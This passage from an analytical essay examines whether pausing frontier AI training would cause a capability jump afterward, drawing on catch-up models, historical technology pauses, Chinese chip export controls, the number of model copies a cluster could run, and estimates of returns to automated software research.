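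The size of the jump is also in dispute. At the recent fivefold yearly growth, the compute used in frontier training runs increases sixteenfold in about 21 months, so the hardware gains of Belrose's ten-year pause would equal less than two years of ordinary growth. The overhang could be much larger if developers had also found better methods or could suddenly spend more money, because those gains would arrive at the same time as the hardware gains.

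Belrose gave diminishing returns to compute as a reason to expect a slow takeoff without a pause, but the same diminishing returns would apply after a pause. By the scaling law that OpenAI fitted in 2020, 16 times as much compute reduces a language model's loss by about 13%. Small reductions in loss can still accompany large gains in ability, but anyone who uses the scaling law to argue that ordinary scaling is gradual must also apply it to compute from an overhang.

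### Whether training now removes the surplus

Another objection is that a surplus might exist even without a pause. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, divided the growth of training compute into two phases. During "ramp-up", developers can spend much more each year, and hardware also improves. Once they reach the most they are willing to spend on a single run, growth comes almost entirely from cheaper hardware. Larger runs now can make takeoff slower only if dangerous AI needs so much compute that it arrives after ramp-up.

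Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run costs $100 million today and nobody will pay more than $10 billion for one. Computing power per dollar doubles every two years. In a normal ramp-up, spending grows tenfold every two years and reaches the limit in year 4. In a faster one, it grows tenfold every year and reaches the limit in year 2. In the third case, a four-year pause holds training at today's level, and then spending grows at the normal rate. The table gives the compute in the largest run as a multiple of today's:

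| Year | Normal ramp-up | Faster ramp-up | Four-year pause, then normal ramp-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 200 | 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 4 |
| 6 | 800 | 800 | 80 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If dangerous AI needs 1,600 times today's compute, it arrives in year 8 in all three cases. A faster ramp-up does not make it arrive sooner and gives people longer to study large models. The case against a pause depends on this situation, in which the pause does not delay dangerous AI but leaves people about eleven months, instead of four years, to study models with at least 400 times today's compute before it arrives.

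If dangerous AI needs only 20 times today's compute, it arrives in year 2 with a normal ramp-up. The largest training run then costs $1 billion, and developers could still do one ten times as large. A faster ramp-up brings dangerous AI about ten months sooner but shrinks this overhang only slightly, since developers could still do a run seven times as large. The pause increases the overhang to about 29 times, but it also delays dangerous AI by three years, to around year 5.

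The example also shows that higher spending can account for much of an overhang. If developers could spend the full $10 billion on the day the pause ended, and could find the chips, they would jump from today's compute to 400 times as much. Cheaper hardware would account for a factor of 4 and higher spending for a factor of 100.

Gloor concluded that opponents of compute limits had two options. They could be confident that dangerous AI would not arrive during ramp-up, which he thought unwarranted. Or they could accept that speeding up makes things worse if it does arrive then, but argue that the benefit is larger if it doesn't. He doubted this too, because slowing down too late cannot be undone, while slowing down too early might be fine. The 1,600-fold case shows that slowing down too early can also do harm, though less than a catastrophe would.

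When Gloor wrote in May 2023, ramp-up was far from finished. An estimate from that April put the computing cost of a language model's final training run at about $40 million, while large technology companies were worth around $1 trillion each. By 2026 spending was still growing quickly, but there was far less room for another hundredfold increase. Anyone who expects dangerous AI to need much more compute than today's models therefore has more reason than in 2023 to take the overhang argument seriously, because that AI would come after ramp-up.

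Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dispute the same step for another reason. On the book's website, they address a version of the argument in which the smartest AI always needs a large share of the world's computing power to run, so no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of fast AIs. They reply that intelligence probably has thresholds. Returning to the comparison with chimpanzees, they argue that the change to human intelligence was gradual but still too quick for other animals to adapt.

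An AI that fills much of the world's hardware might likewise be just clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips. A thousand faster and smarter AIs could soon follow. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person needs about as much as a large light bulb, so AI should have a lot of room to become more efficient.

The comparison with a person shows that much greater efficiency is physically possible, but not that an AI could achieve it quickly. New chips would take years to manufacture, though better algorithms could run on existing chips at once. The potential for greater efficiency is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on full use of the hardware to keep takeoff slow.

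### What people learn from successive models

People on both sides of the pause debate support the claim that a jump is especially dangerous. Belrose cited Yudkowsky and Soares, who think alignment is so hard largely because developers must get it right on the first critical attempt. She argued that in a slow takeoff each system is only somewhat more powerful than the one before, so developers can find and correct mistakes and use well-tested models to help align the next one.

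As historical evidence, she cited the period before GPT-3 in 2020, which she called the last "pause" for alignment research. Researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory and small experiments, and in her opinion achieved very little. She thought a pause would bring back those conditions.

One important weakness of the comparison is that researchers before 2020 had no capable language models to study, but would have had GPT-4 during a pause at that level. Gloor made a related point about the suggestion, by Christiano and others, that the world would have been better off if GPT-3 had appeared years earlier. GPT-3 may have been unusually informative, because it confirmed several assumptions about how modern AI works and made new kinds of alignment experiment possible. Researchers might learn less from a later model of the same general type.

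Belrose also thought that developers could already align GPT-4 quite well. If so, researchers would soon have little left to learn from it and would need stronger models. One commenter objected that developers had only taught the model to play a nicer character, which is different from giving it the right goals. On that view, researchers still had a great deal to learn from existing models.

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers grow AI systems by training them rather than designing their goals piece by piece, and that nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its developers want. They doubt that releasing ever smarter AIs as fast as possible would help people learn how.

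They also refer to earlier work by Soares on why alignment needs serial effort, in which each step depends on the one before. Sandberg thought the same was true of AI research. If so, the number of years left before dangerous AI is what matters. In the formula above, a year now is worth about as much as a later year, so *r* is close to 1, and a pause helps by however much it delays dangerous AI. But if catch-up is complete, a pause causes no delay, and the need for serial effort is no reason to pause.

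Gloor thought waiting for more advanced AI to help with safety research had its own risks. He expected AI to speed up the easily automated parts of research first, not the hardest parts of alignment. People might also fail to recognise the critical period when it came. If they did recognise it, they still could not stay in it for long, because algorithms would keep improving even under the strictest limit on compute. Anyone who wants extra time near the end may therefore have to start slowing down earlier.

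### Altman's data centres

Yudkowsky and Soares also question whether OpenAI believed its own argument. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, used overhang in 2023 as an excuse to move as fast as possible, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. A commenter on LessWrong had already argued, when Altman was seeking money for chip manufacturing, that someone who fears a surplus of hardware should not want to speed up chip production.

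OpenAI has given capability and revenue as the reasons for its build-out. In autumn 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that more compute was the key to more revenue. He expected the project to take years and to need new ideas in everything from chips and power to robotics. OpenAI soon reported commitments to about 30 gigawatts of computing, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion. It said it was comfortable with this because it expected its revenue and the capability of its models to grow, and that it eventually hoped to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week.

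How far this contradicts the 2023 footnote depends on the kind of overhang. A company that uses new chips for larger training runs as soon as they arrive builds up little training overhang. But OpenAI's reason for wanting AGI soon seems to have been that hardware would still be scarce, and buying hardware as fast as possible makes it less scarce. The same chips could later run many more copies of whatever the company trains. Sandberg and Bostrom had both drawn the opposite lesson from the classical argument, seeing benefits in slower hardware progress.

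Some readers had doubted OpenAI's sincerity from the beginning. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The build-out makes such doubts more reasonable and is a good reason not to accept the overhang argument on Altman's authority. It does not show that the argument is wrong, since people who do not run AI companies have made it too.

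## Whether AI progress would catch up after a pause

How much a pause delays dangerous AI depends on how far developers catch up once it ends. Nobody has ever paused frontier training worldwide, so there is no direct evidence. The best indirect evidence comes from other technologies whose development stopped and later resumed, and from Chinese AI companies, which have had limited access to the best chips since 2022.

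### Two simple models

In "Cruxes for overhang", on the AI Impacts blog, Stein-Perlman described two extremes. In the first, AI has an underlying curve of progress, and a company returns to that curve as soon as it is allowed to train. In the second, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped. If AI improves by one unit a year and a pause lasts from year 2 to year 5, then with full catch-up AI jumps from 2 units to 5 when the pause ends. Without catch-up, AI doesn't reach 5 units until year 8 and stays three years behind permanently.

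The answer also matters to a leading company that pauses on its own. If progress fully catches up, the company can stop for a year and then return to the position it would have had. Otherwise, it permanently loses a year of its lead.

Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute was what held AI back, and developers who suddenly get more of it should catch up quickly. But the model would probably have been a lot weaker, because in 2018 the transformer was a year old and OpenAI had not yet fitted its scaling laws. That counts against full catch-up after a pause on all AI research. It counts less against catch-up after a pause on large training runs alone, because researchers could keep learning from small ones.

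Stein-Perlman expected an outcome between the extremes, partly because developers learn from practice. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better for a company that did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, though he did not know how much better. Some algorithmic improvements also become possible, or worth using, only at a larger scale. A company that skips the intermediate models has to learn these things after the pause.

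Each generation of AI also helps to produce the next by earning revenue, attracting investors and researchers, speeding up research and generating useful data. A paused company still gets these benefits from its existing models, but it misses the additional benefits of better ones. Frightening new abilities could instead slow progress by turning governments or the public against it. Stein-Perlman judged that these effects speed up progress overall, which makes full catch-up even less realistic.

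A mathematical model in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a result between the extremes. In its main scenario, a company's compute quadruples every year whether or not the company trains anything. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year, and better AI speeds research up further. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. If it pauses for the first 12 months, a milestone that it would have reached in month *t* arrives in month *p*, where:

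2^(*p*/12) = 2^(*t*/12) + 1

For the last milestone, *t* is 18 and *p* is about 23.2. The year-long pause therefore delays the end of the process by just over five months, close to Christiano's guess that AI would recover half of a lost year. The company starts again a full year late, without any jump to make up the lost time. At first it improves about twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without a pause, and this advantage gradually shrinks.

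The result depends on compute continuing to grow during the pause. If compute only doubles in that year, the same equations give a delay of about eight months, and if it doesn't grow at all, the delay is the full twelve months. Gan presents the scenario's numbers as judgements, not estimates, so the model is stronger evidence that partial catch-up is possible than of how much would occur.

### How large the jump could be

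A simple formula gives the largest jump that developers could make after a pause of *T* years:

Possible jump = *h*^*T* × *a*^*T* × *s*^*T*

Here *h* is the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, *a* is the yearly gain from better algorithms, and *s* is the yearly growth in what developers will spend on one training run. The result is an upper limit on the increase in effective compute, because it assumes that developers can use all three gains at once and lose nothing by skipping the models in between.

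A reader commenting on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024), a LessWrong post that defends pauses, did this calculation for three years. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was about four times as good at running AI models as the card before it. The commenter expected three more generations during the pause, which gives 4³, or 64 times the computing power for the same money. Algorithms had improved faster than hardware, so the commenter allowed another factor of 64 for them. If spending doubled every year, that added a factor of 8:

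64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

Measured gains in hardware alone give a far smaller number. Epoch AI found that hardware has improved by 49% a year since 2023, which compounds to a factor of about 3.3 over three years (1.49³). The 90% range for the yearly rate is 36% to 66%, so the three-year factor could be from 2.5 to 4.6.

The two answers differ by a factor of about 10,000, which is the product of a factor of 19 from the commenter's faster hardware, 64 from algorithms and 8 from spending. The commenter clearly overestimated hardware progress. Nvidia has released a new generation of graphics cards about every two years, not every year, and newer chips also cost more. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, a chip from 2025, is about 200 times as powerful as its P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much. A dollar therefore bought 37 times as much computing after nine years, which is less than the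 commenter expected after three.

| What grows during a three-year pause | Possible jump |
|---|---|
| Hardware only, at 22% a year because demand for chips falls | 1.8-fold |
| Hardware only, at the measured 49% a year | 3.3-fold |
| Hardware at 49% a year, algorithms fourfold a year | 210-fold |
| Hardware at 49% a year, algorithms fourfold, spending twofold | 1,700-fold |
| The commenter's figures: hardware fourfold, algorithms fourfold, spending twofold | 33,000-fold |

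Still, the commenter's total is not absurd as a description of progress without a pause. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, and Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Combined with measured hardware growth, those rates give about a 140,000-fold increase in three years. So most of the disagreement is about which kinds of progress would continue during a pause.

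The commenter expected a pause to cap only the largest training runs, and pointed out that much of the work on making models run faster came from hobbyists with ordinary computers. Another commenter thought such a cap would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place.

Algorithms might still improve more slowly under a cap that also limited experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as dependent on the compute available for experiments. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth of research compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families,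 and found that the time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate in both. Two families are not much evidence, and the model leaves out any effect of extra research labour, which is less believable now that AI agents do a lot of the research.

The model of Whitfill and colleagues gives only weak grounds for doubting that AI progress would catch up after a pause. When research compute grows fivefold a year, about 80% of all research compute ever used dates from the past twelve months. If developers returned to their old compute trend, they would soon have run far more experiments than they had missed. Algorithms would then return close to their old trend too, probably within a year or two. Catch-up therefore depends on whether compute itself returns to trend.

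Some agreements could even make the hardware factor larger. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 while they kept building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033, or 30 times as much as cheaper chips alone would allow at the measured rate. Researchers could keep inventing algorithms, but an international body would forbid the dangerous ones. Anyone who broke the agreement could run the forbidden algorithms on the new hardware almost immediately.

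### Other technologies that stopped and started

Stein-Perlman doubted that history contains a great comparison for a pause in AI. Such a comparison would need a technology with something like training compute that kept increasing until an outside event stopped it. In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, also writing for AI Impacts, looked for cases of overhang in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* and found none.

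Heninger looked through several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which record how a product's cost and output changed over time. AI Impacts' own study of sudden technological progress has 21 cases, mostly of record performances. He looked for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. He counted this pattern as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the later growth came from an input that had improved during the pause. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

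The nearest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and there was little progress after that until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the record rose extremely fast for two years. It did not quite return to the old trend before progress stopped again.

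This is a small-scale example of the mechanism that people fear for AI. Heninger gave it little weight because land speed records have hardly any economic or military value, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. If the records had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier, and progress would have been smoother. That is a reasonable point about the years after the war, but it applies less to a legal pause, which would prohibit companies from training larger models even if they badly wanted to.

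The graph for fibre-optic cables looked most like the predicted one. It plots the amount of data a cable can carry multiplied by the distance. Progress paused, then rose sharply and rejoined the earlier trend, but the cause was technical. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. Neither case involved an outside restriction, so both are closer to the classical argument, in which researchers have to wait for a missing idea, than to the argument about pauses.

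The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and fully lifted the ban in 1933. Industry in general improved a great deal in those years, and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers might have returned with much lower costs. Heninger could not find comparable cost data from before and after the ban. He found that Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. But the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend, so consumption is a poor guide to production costs.

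Predictions about nuclear power show how much catch-up people expect when a restriction ends. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules made them far more expensive. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut construction costs to a tenth of today's. Heninger calculated that a return to the old trend would make construction a million times cheaper, which nobody predicts. However, he fitted that trend to data from only 1963 to 1966, and admitted that costs would probably not have followed it for long. One commenter noted that the price of materials would have stopped the fall much sooner, but still expected some catch-up once the industry had rebuilt its workforce and factories. These predictions remain untested because governments have not removed the rules.

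### Why overhangs might be rare

Heninger suggested several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments seldom impose a restriction for a fixed time and then remove it completely. When a restriction comes up for renewal, the people who won it still have influence, while the restricted industry has less money to oppose it. Bans that do end are often followed by stricter rules than existed before them. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with guidelines the next year, and the field still has tighter rules than it did before the halt.

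This makes a jump less likely only by making a sudden end to the pause less likely, and it leaves open what would happen if the pause did end suddenly. Stein-Perlman listed several ways that could happen: a law could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it out of fear of a foreign rival. Heninger also cited work by Zach Freitas-Groff on narrowly decided state referendums, which found that about 40% of the policies were still in force after several decades. That is a high rate, but most of the policies had ended.

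A ban may also lead investors to move their money elsewhere and students to choose other careers. A company cannot replace experienced staff as quickly as it can raise money. This seems less of a problem for AI companies in 2026 than it did in 2023, because they have large revenues from models they could keep selling during a pause on training.

Heninger's last explanation was that a pause reduces demand for the technology's main input. AI is one of the largest markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, Google's AI chips. If AI companies buy fewer chips, chips should improve more slowly, and there will be less new hardware to catch up with.

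He concluded that overhang is plausible enough to worry about but should not be the default expectation. He thought AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all.

The study supports that conclusion less strongly than its several hundred graphs might suggest. A graph is relevant only if an outside restriction stopped the technology's progress while its main input kept improving, and the restriction then ended. Heninger did not say how many graphs met those conditions. If only two or three did, a partial match in land speed records is not obviously evidence that overhangs are rare.

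Readers suggested another case, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the building of large warships. The United States began the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. One reader counted each escort carrier as 30% of a large one and found the total rose more than eightfold by 1945, from 7.3 to 61.2. Aircraft had improved greatly in the meantime. Heninger found what seemed to be an overhang in navy tonnage for the United States and perhaps Italy, but a naval history expert convinced him that the data were sometimes wrong by a factor of 10. The United States would also have built many carriers in a war with Japan even without the treaty.

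Something similar happened in AI after 2012, when training compute grew rapidly. This growth took years and did not follow a ban, but it shows that AI developers can use stored-up hardware once they have a reason to.

### An input with other buyers

A reader of Heninger's study raised a more basic objection. Perhaps most technologies don't develop an overhang because their bottleneck is research into the technology itself, and little else that could advance them improves when that research stops. For AI, the bottleneck might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. In that case, hundreds of graphs of other technologies would provide very little evidence about AI.

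The land speed record fits this objection well. Racing teams bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so the engines improved just as fast while the record went unbroken. Heninger made the same observation and expected less catch-up in technologies that account for more of the demand for their inputs. AI now accounts for nearly all the demand for the chips it needs, but AI companies also use those chips for things other than training.

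*Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes the fullest case that a pause would slow every input to AI progress. It divides the inputs into hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes software tools and teams of talented people working on the same problem. If companies could not train larger models, they would want less of all of these, so investment in chip design, factories and research would fall, and fewer people would enter the field. According to the post, a sudden jump would be a more serious concern if a pause held back only one input.

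Many of these steps also have to happen in order. Engineers cannot install chips before a factory has made them, or train on them before a data centre has power. According to the post, using up a large overhang might therefore take nearly as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause. It cited the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence, since companies could not get enough hardware even when they had the money and permission to use it.

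In the comments, the reader who had calculated the 32,000-fold jump argued instead that a three-year pause would give factories and competitors time to catch up with demand. The reader attributed the shortage to limits on how fast factories can expand and to Nvidia's having little competition, which let it sell fewer chips at higher prices. The post's defender answered that a manufacturer already cautious during a boom would be even more cautious if its largest customers suddenly needed less.

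The critics' best reply was that customers would still want to use existing models. If all five leading developers use about half their compute to serve users, as OpenAI did in 2025, their research and training take up about a fifth of the world's AI chips. Losing a fifth of demand would set chip makers back by only two or three months at the stock's recent growth rate. Another commenter expected existing orders and plans to keep chip research going for a few years, and thought a pause would have to last at least five years to discourage people from entering the field.

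The calculation leaves out companies' expectations about future models. Companies are building data centres partly for models that they expect to be much better and to earn much more than today's. If training stopped, demand for existing models might grow for a year or two as businesses learned to use them, then level off. So a short pause would probably slow chip progress only a little, while a long one could slow it considerably, especially if investors believed that the pause would last.

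How quickly developers could use an overhang also depends on whether they kept serving existing models during the pause. A company that kept adding chips to its data centres to serve customers could switch many of them to training on the day the pause ended. If it had stopped building, it would have to start again, and since very large data centres take about two years to build, it could only gradually bring cheaper chips into its largest training runs.

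According to the 2024 post, speed matters more than the size of the overhang. People who fear a jump usually want as much time as possible with AI that is nearly dangerous. If they expect that period to last about two years without a pause, a pause would shorten it substantially only if developers then used up the overhang in a few months. The 3.3-fold gain from cheaper hardware equals about nine months of ordinary growth in training compute, so even an instant jump of that size would shorten the period by less than a year. Better algorithms and higher spending could shorten it by much more.

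### Chinese AI under export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, which is the nearest thing to a cap on some developers while hardware improves elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's price data, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American rules, offered about a third of the H100's computing power per dollar, and this barely changed in 2024 and 2025. By late 2025, Nvidia's best-selling chip elsewhere offered 2.3 times as much as the H100, or about seven times as much as the H20. These figures are based on peak speed and ignore memory, where the H20 was relatively strong.

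Chinese companies nevertheless stayed close. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese developers are prominent among those releasing models with freely available weights, and the best of these models have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported a 2.7% performance gap between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

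These figures are less precise than they look, because a small difference in scores can represent several months of progress. scaling01 also points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at irregular intervals and that scores rarely match exactly. The measured gap therefore depends on whether an analyst compares a Chinese model with the American model scoring just above it or just below it.

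How Chinese companies kept up is in dispute. One explanation is that scarce hardware made them more efficient. Another is that they trained their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. US federal agencies accused six companies of this in September 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts did not think distillation was the only explanation. Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries, so the controls never limited them to the hardware they could import.

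The Chinese experience suggests that a limit on hardware will not stop progress in software, which counts against the lowest estimates in the table, at least for a pause that leaves research legal. But Chinese companies had American ones to learn from, and in a worldwide pause no leader would still be moving ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country six months behind the leader that gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas spreading from abroad. If the leader stops, that country needs twelve months to close the six-month gap, because there is less and less to copy. The 81% comes from fitting the model to assumed numbers, so it only illustrates how much a follower's speed could overstate progress in a worldwide pause.

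Export controls also don't show what happens when a restriction ends, because the United States has changed the rules several times but has never suddenly given Chinese companies unlimited access to the best chips. In November 2026, it began a test of the opposite kind when it moved to close off their access to chips abroad. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to become twelve or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. If Moonshot slows down that much, compute will have mattered more to its progress than its recent models suggested, and it would gain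 more from suddenly getting the chips back.

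## Many copies and better algorithms on existing hardware

A developer can be short of chips for training, as Moonshot is, and still own enough to run a million copies of its latest model. Better algorithms also let the same chips do more each year. Current arguments for a sudden takeoff mostly start from these two facts and do not depend on a stock of idle computers.

### From one training run to a million copies

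Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token of training text, and running the model takes two per weight for every token. Suppose a model has *N* weights, a developer trains it on *D* tokens in *T* seconds, and each copy then writes *w* tokens per second:

Speed of the training cluster = 6 × *N* × *D* ÷ *T*

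Speed that one copy needs = 2 × *N* × *w*

Number of copies = 3 × *D* ÷ (*T* × *w*)

Model size cancels out, because a model with more weights needs a proportionally faster cluster to train on the same text in the same time.

Companies seldom publish the size of their best models, but a plausible size follows from the training compute. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as xAI spent on Grok 4, over 100 days, and uses 20 tokens of text per weight, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla. The model then has about 2 trillion weights and trains on about 41 trillion tokens. If each copy writes ten words a second, or roughly 13 tokens, the cluster can run:

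3 × 4.1 × 10¹³ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 13) ≈ 1.1 million copies

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Chips often spend more time waiting for memory when they run a model than when they train one. If they did only a third as much useful work, there would be about 370,000 copies. A developer who trained a smaller model on more text would get more copies.

The earlier guess that GPT-4's training chips could run 1,250 copies was a count of installations of the model. One installation can work on many texts at once, and here each text counts as a separate copy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same method and estimates that a frontier model of its time could probably run as hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years.

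The number of copies rises with the amount of training text. Under DeepMind's recipe, a run with 100 times the compute uses ten times as much text, so if it lasts as long, its hardware can run ten times as many copies. Larger training runs therefore enlarge the classical overhang, while shrinking the training overhang.

### How much work the copies do

A million copies may do much less work than a million people, because the first AI to match human experts may have to reason at great length before it answers. In Forethought's example, an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, so ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. At 1,000 seconds of thinking for each second of expert work, the cluster in the example above would do the work of about 1,100 people.

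Teams of agents use up capacity in a similar way. If one agent plans a job, ten carry out parts of it and nine check the results, each job occupies 20 copies, and the cluster has room for 55,000 such teams. Forethought expects the capacity needed per job to fall soon after AI can first do the work.

Customers also want the chips, and their demand keeps growing. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. When a training run ends, the cluster normally goes straight to the next run or to paying customers.

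A company that wanted a large workforce of AI researchers would therefore have to take chips from other uses, but it might not need many. In the example, the cluster has the power of about 193,000 H100s, so each H100 runs between five and six copies. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could have run over 9 million copies of such a model. A tenth of those chips could have run nearly a million. Commercial demand makes the copies expensive, but a company could well decide to pay for them if it expected them to speed up its research.

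### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely by field. Forethought collected several, all of them measuring how long it took for the compute needed for a fixed result to halve:

| What researchers measured | Period | Time to halve the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Running image-recognition models | 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Training image-recognition models | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
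| Training language models | 2012–2023 | 8 months (5 to 14) |
| Training programs to play Go | A shorter period | 4 months |
| Training programs to play the video game Dota | A shorter period | 25 days |

Fast algorithmic progress is not guaranteed. In one survey of algorithms outside AI, nearly half the families had hardly improved on large problems over several decades.

Forethought estimated that the compute needed to train or run a language model halves about every six months, a fourfold gain per year. Ho's more recent best guess is a tenfold gain per year, or a halving every 3.6 months, and his range for the halving time is one year down to about two months. If the compute needed to run a model falls as fast as the compute needed to train it, a cluster that can run 1.1 million copies today could run 2.2 million in a year at the slow end of Ho's range, 11 million at his best guess and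 55 million at the fast end.

Prices also reflect this progress. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that it fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

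Better chips explain only a small part of this 13-fold annual fall in prices. If computing per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, something else must account for the remaining factor of nearly nine. Much of that is probably better software, but prices also depend on profit margins. AI companies' losses may well make AI look cheaper than it is, but a constant subsidy would not make prices keep falling.

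The price falls fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. If human-level AI followed the same pattern, it could be rare and expensive when it appeared and common a year later, even with no new chips.

But benchmark questions are easier to price than ordinary work. Another reader pointed out that finishing a job also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected the cost of all this to fall much more slowly.

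### When progress feeds on itself

So far, people have done most of the work of improving algorithms. A software intelligence explosion would begin if AI systems took over that work and each improvement gave them enough extra research capacity to find the next one sooner. Forethought illustrates this condition with a simplified model in which AI systems do research and write papers, and a certain number of papers doubles the number of these AI researchers that the same chips can run.

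Suppose there is one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. If each later doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 6 and 18 papers. The workforce only doubles each time, so these doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. The whole infinite series of doublings then adds up to eight months, so progress in this model becomes infinite by that point. Physical limits would stop it earlier.

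Forethought measures this balance with a number called *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. "Doubling" here means that the same chips do twice as much useful thinking, either because they run twice as many copies or because each copy has become correspondingly better. Each doubling then takes longer or shorter than the previous one by a factor of:

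2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1 the factor is 1, and software doubles at a steady rate. Above 1 the doublings speed up, and below 1 they slow down. If the first doubling takes a month, which Forethought considers plausible once AI has automated all the research, progress goes as follows:

| *r* | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
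| 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Even progress that slows over time can be fast at the start. At *r* = 0.7, AI improves about 30-fold in the first year, which Forethought thinks may be similar to recent yearly progress from hardware, spending and software combined. This improvement would happen when AI was already good enough to do all the research.

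Epoch AI estimated *r* at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (the field of Bixby's planning problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought adjusted these upwards to a best guess of 1 to 4, because measures of efficiency don't count new abilities or improvements made after the main training.

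Holding the hardware fixed would make research harder, so Forethought then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. According to the table, a 1,024-fold improvement would take just over three months if *r* is 2 and 85 years if it is 0.5. The adjustments are informed guesses, and they largely determine whether the estimate is above or below 1. *r* must eventually drop to zero as software approaches its physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those are.

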